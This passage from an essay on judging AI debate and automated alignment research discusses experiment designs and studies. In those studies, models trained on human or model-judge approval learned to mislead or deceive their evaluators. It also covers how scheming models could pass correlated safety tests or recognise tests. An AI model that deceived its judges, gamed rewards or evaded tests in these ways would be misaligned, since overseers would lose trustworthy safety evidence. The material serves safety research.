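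A judge can also reject a bad argument for the wrong reason, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use these collections to test whether a debate leads the judge to the actual error. In philosophy, a judge could likewise reject the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs but blame the wrong premise.

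Recchia and his co-authors also warn that debate could reward the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more accurate. A model may predict the next word of a document well without being able to explain the patterns behind its prediction. Similarly, an experienced reader may recognize irony in a sentence without being able to explain why. That reader would lose a debate to someone who had a less perceptive reading but more quotations to support it.

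### What debate could still deliver, and how to measure it

A judge who cannot settle a dispute could still use debate to check parts of it. Similarly, the LMCA researchers hoped to grade arguments without deciding whether their conclusions were right.

Exposing misquotation is the easiest benefit of debate to test. Researchers could take essays on a little-known story, alter some of the quotations, and give the essays to judges alone, with one critic's comments, or with a full debate. The judges should be able to consult the story, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when judges checked what the critic claimed. The researchers should count false accusations as well as correct ones, because a false accusation can also help a debater win. If the essays contain 10 altered quotations and 90 genuine ones, a critic who flags nine of each has found almost every altered quotation,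 but half of the accusations are false.

The same experiment could measure confirmation bias without an answer key. Researchers would put an altered quotation in one essay that supports the judge's view and in another that opposes it. Judges who miss the alteration more often in essays they agree with are biased, whichever reading is correct.

Researchers could test whether debate brings out neglected evidence by asking experts on each side to list in advance the evidence any good account must address. For the killings at Józefów, Goldhagen might list the testimony that too many men volunteered, and Browning might list the policeman who ran into the woods. After a debate, judges would write down from memory the main evidence for and against each explanation, and researchers would count how many of the listed items appeared. They should compare these judges with others who spent the same time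 reading the sources. They should also record what neither debater mentioned, since both models may leave out the same evidence.

Narrowing a dispute is harder to measure, because people and models can come to agree for bad reasons. When Carro and her colleagues used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as a panel of judges in 2026, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), and having the right answer did not stop them from switching.

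Researchers should therefore look at more than the verdicts. Before and after the debate, each judge could give a probability for the overall reading and for the smaller claims behind it, and name the claim that would most change their mind. Debate has narrowed the dispute if judges on opposite sides agree on more of the smaller claims than before and identify the same remaining disagreement, even if neither changes sides. A follower of Wilson and an opponent might both accept that Mrs. Grose mentioned another man, and differ only over whether this explains the governess's description of Quint. Researchers should then repeat the debate with different models and a different speaking order. If the remaining disagreement changes each time, it probably depends on what the debaters chose to argue about.

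The same judges could help to detect steering. Two groups would watch debaters prove the same true claim about the novella. One group's debaters would be secretly instructed to make the governess seem unstable, and the other's to make her seem reliable. The researchers would then ask both groups whether she imagines the ghosts, a question nobody had debated. The difference between the groups' answers would measure how far the debaters had steered them while proving a true claim.

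## What follows for using AI to do research that people cannot reliably check?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, also have to judge arguments that have no agreed correct answer. They hope to hand much of their research to AI, partly because AI may advance faster than people can study it. Some of this research produces results that anyone can measure, but some rests on argument, such as whether findings from tests on today's models apply to a much more capable one. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe such an argument when an AI writes it.

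Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, they check whether a number has improved. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask vaguer questions about what an experiment shows, but can test the answers with more experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. Relativity counts as normal science here, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions.

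Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people should be able to evaluate about as well as they evaluate physics. People have a weaker record of evaluating the conceptual part, which includes overall strategies, theories of how AI might become dangerous, and methods that nobody can test yet. Analytic philosophers agree to a reasonable extent about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers, but Carlsmith still finds their level of disagreement worrying.

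AI already does well at the easiest kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They scored the methods on existing benchmarks. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not. But models trained with the agents' leading methods also did better than the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

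These benchmarks cannot establish whether a model that scores well on honesty would be honest in untested situations. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

### How honest work could lead to a false assurance

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. The plan ends in a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that even if the AI doing the research is not scheming, it could help to produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

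Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think that a safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. The first is judging what indirect tests imply, because researchers cannot safely give a model the chance to do serious harm and have to test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation. The second is combining many such results into one probability.

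The low agreement among peer reviewers, who make a similar kind of judgement, supports the claim that these tasks are fuzzy. But disagreement does not show that judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who largely agreed, wrongly, that light travelled through a substance called the aether.

Human approval does not establish that research is correct. The best evidence comes from tasks that do have correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two ways of training models to answer questions and write programs. Models trained with an imperfect reward based on human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct work, the models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task,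 this was because the models' explanations were unconvincing. So approval and correctness can each rise without the other. Nobody can measure the gap between them on a contested question, but there is no reason to expect it to be smaller there.

**Errors that reviewers miss.** Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to find them. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors that reviewers would catch and 10 that they would miss. If training removes 95 of the first group and none of the second, the reports are much better overall, with 15 errors instead of 110, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 9% to 67%. The reports would get worse only if training also rewarded the hidden errors, for instance because a false result looked more impressive than a true one.

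Models trained to score well with a model judge can learn to deceive it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models' scores rose with those judges but fell with the larger model. When the small judges reasoned first, the trained models also scored well with the larger model, but they did so by learning to deceive it. One of these models won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark judged by another model.

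The two kinds of small judge had differed much less in an ordinary test of agreement with the larger model, so the researchers could not have used that test to predict what happened in training. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to exploit a model judge's weaknesses, but not that people would have missed the same errors, because the researchers discovered the deception by reading the answers.

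One remedy is to break a hard task into parts that people can check, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that some parts will still be contested. For example, a supervisor may have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. Two experts could accept every measurement and still disagree about this, much as Browning and Goldhagen drew opposite conclusions from the same testimony.

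The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a judgement into smaller ones makes it more reliable. The LMCA raters often agreed less on centrality and strength than on the product of the two, and the finer criteria that Dev and colleagues tried tended to make model judges less accurate. But critics can check quotations more reliably than whole readings. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole task, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

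Even correct findings can mislead when researchers combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all depend on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers fails together.

Suppose that an honest model passes a certain kind of test 80% of the time and a scheming model passes 40% of the time, and that a supervisor starts by thinking the two equally likely. If a model passes ten independent tests, the odds that it is honest are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, so the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass as often as an honest one. The odds that it is scheming are then

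0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The probability is about 9%, more than 90 times as high, and further tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. For a similar reason, ten model judges with related errors can provide less evidence than two independent ones.

Research done by AI seems likely to contain related errors. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the AI agents' methods for stopping models from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs used the same basic approach, in which a model learns from its own better answers. If that approach had a hidden flaw, nearly all the methods would share it. The agents could read one another's results, which probably explains part of the similarity, but human researchers also copy what works.

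The remaining premise is that people will find AI's errors harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI may make mistakes no person would think to look for, use concepts people cannot follow, and produce more work than anyone has time to review. For example, an AI might store a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. This premise is mostly a prediction. They acknowledge that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily, as the LMCA raters did with weak critiques by models.

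In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The evidence makes such a failure plausible but does not show how likely it is. It also does not show that using only human researchers would be safer, since they also share biases and would have less time for each problem.

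### Judging the research and judging the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while someone who knows no string theory can ask about its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a consistent story. The same alibi would be weaker evidence from an AI that could easily invent one.

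A blind panel judges only the output, which is the right way to compare essays. A supervisor deciding whether to rely on an AI's research should also consider how the AI behaves when people can check its work and, if possible, evidence from its internal workings about its aims. This evidence is also limited. If a model never misquotes Henry James, a critic can trust its next quotation more, but learns little about whether its next interpretation will be good.

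Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because AI need only match the best human alignment researchers at first, and work at that level should be easier to evaluate than work far beyond it. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as devising business strategies. Most importantly, Carlsmith thinks AI could soon run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, including on how to evaluate conceptual research. These experiments would be normal science, so people could check them comparatively well.

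Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher of this standard without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but agrees that showing it to be safe would involve combining many kinds of evidence. This is the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people can make this final judgement largely by themselves. They might manage it with a few dozen experiments, but with thousands of AI-written papers they would probably need AI to choose which ones to read, and would then have to trust its choice.

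### Will skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could train AI on tasks with correct answers and hope that it also improves on contested ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on small models in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained some copies on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers, and others on open-ended requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score the answers. These are the results for one model with 4 billion parameters.

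| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved answers to open-ended requests a great deal, but less than training on such requests did. More checkable questions don't seem to have closed the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many won only 65.0% of its comparisons. But a model judged the comparisons, so part of the gap could reflect preferences that the judge shared with the reward model. The open-ended requests were also ordinary chatbot requests, which are much easier to judge than an argument about whether an AI is safe.

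Results from LMCA are less encouraging. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before rating critiques made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it did not carry over to philosophy. Newer models rate critiques much better, but their training has changed in many ways, so it is unclear whether training on checkable tasks caused the improvement.

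Bowkis and colleagues point out another problem with choosing the training task. A developer who wants an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI could predict their results perfectly without learning how to tell whether a model is honest.

Carlsmith proposes training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still evaluate, before relying on it for problems that they can't. This would be most convincing if researchers predicted the results in advance and were right across many subjects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ended, because the researchers know how it turned out and the model does not. Even after a long run of correct predictions, the pattern could still break at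 the next level of difficulty.

### A few thousand expert ratings

Researchers could also train a judge model on experts' ratings of arguments and use it to train other models. Collecting the ratings need not take long. LMCA's experts took an average of about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a short position. At that speed, the 2,140 ratings that Epoch AI reports would take one person one to three months of full-time work, though longer texts would take more time. After training on ratings like these, the small judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did better on critiques that were not in its training data.

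The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues shows why success on unseen critiques is not enough. Researchers should also train a model to score highly with the judge, and regularly have experts rate the model's arguments without seeing the judge's scores. The method is working if the experts' ratings keep rising along with the judge's scores. If the experts' ratings stay flat or fall while the judge's scores rise, the model has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. Some of the experts should come from outside the group that supplied the original ratings.

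*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which about 80% of the answers that a judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, even as the model being trained changes. This is sensible for mathematics, but on a contested question researchers could only check whether about 80% of experts would accept the answers. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would therefore still be predicting experts' opinions.

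### Learning from fields without answer keys

Philosophers and historians make some progress without an answer key. They criticise one another's arguments, and many spend years on a problem because they want to know the answer. In other fields, people such as investors also bet on ideas and later find out who was right.

Developers could reward an AI when reviewers like its work, but reviewers may like work that is wrong. They could let it think about a problem for a long time and then train it on its own conclusions, which will help only if it already reasons well. Or they could train it to make forecasts and reward arguments that improve them. That would suit claims about what AI systems will do, but events rarely settle philosophical disputes.

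*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) suggests using a field's own methods to check reasoning in "semi-verifiable" subjects such as philosophy and poetry, whose standards are hard to turn into rules. Experts would help describe how good work in their field is done, as well as mark the results. For example, a philosopher might require every definition to survive a search for counterexamples. Experts may still disagree, as they did in the Counterexample Game about which counterexamples were valid.

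Carlsmith proposes a test that would work even in philosophy. Researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who fail to notice them, and see whether a method helps those people notice more of them. Success would be good evidence that the method exposes the kinds of mistake researchers know how to plant, but weaker evidence that it exposes mistakes nobody has thought of.

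### Where the comparison with literature and history fails

The comparison is strongest where researchers have to interpret evidence they already share. When a model explains its own motives, a supervisor has to decide whether to believe it, as Goldhagen and Browning had to decide whether to believe the policemen's excuses. Excluding all such statements would discard some true ones, but allowing them as evidence gives a dishonest model a way to mislead.

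But a model either will or will not behave dangerously in a given situation, whereas there may be no fact about whether James's ghosts are real. Critics can accept two readings of Karen Blixen's old woman without choosing between them. A company deciding whether to release a model has to act, and it can't treat "safe" and "unsafe" as equally rewarding interpretations.

Alignment researchers also have a great advantage over historians because they can copy a model, change one detail of its situation and run it again. Browning cannot observe how the battalion would have acted at Józefów under different orders. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem critics don't have when they study a novella.

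Events will eventually show whether some safety claims were right, but they are a poor test of claims about rare disasters. If each new model release carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still be about a 50% chance of no disaster in fourteen releases, and an assessor who had put the risk at 1% would then seem to have been right. Supervisors can learn more from predictions about smaller, more frequent events, such as how often a model will try to cheat on a new set of tasks, because they can check many of them. An assessor who predicts these well has earned some trust, though a scheming model might behave normally on every small task.

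Some claims in safety research can never be tested against events, such as claims about which values an AI ought to have or how much risk is acceptable in return for its benefits. Alignment researchers who disagree on these questions have no agreed answer to check against, much like philosophers who disagree about Kant.
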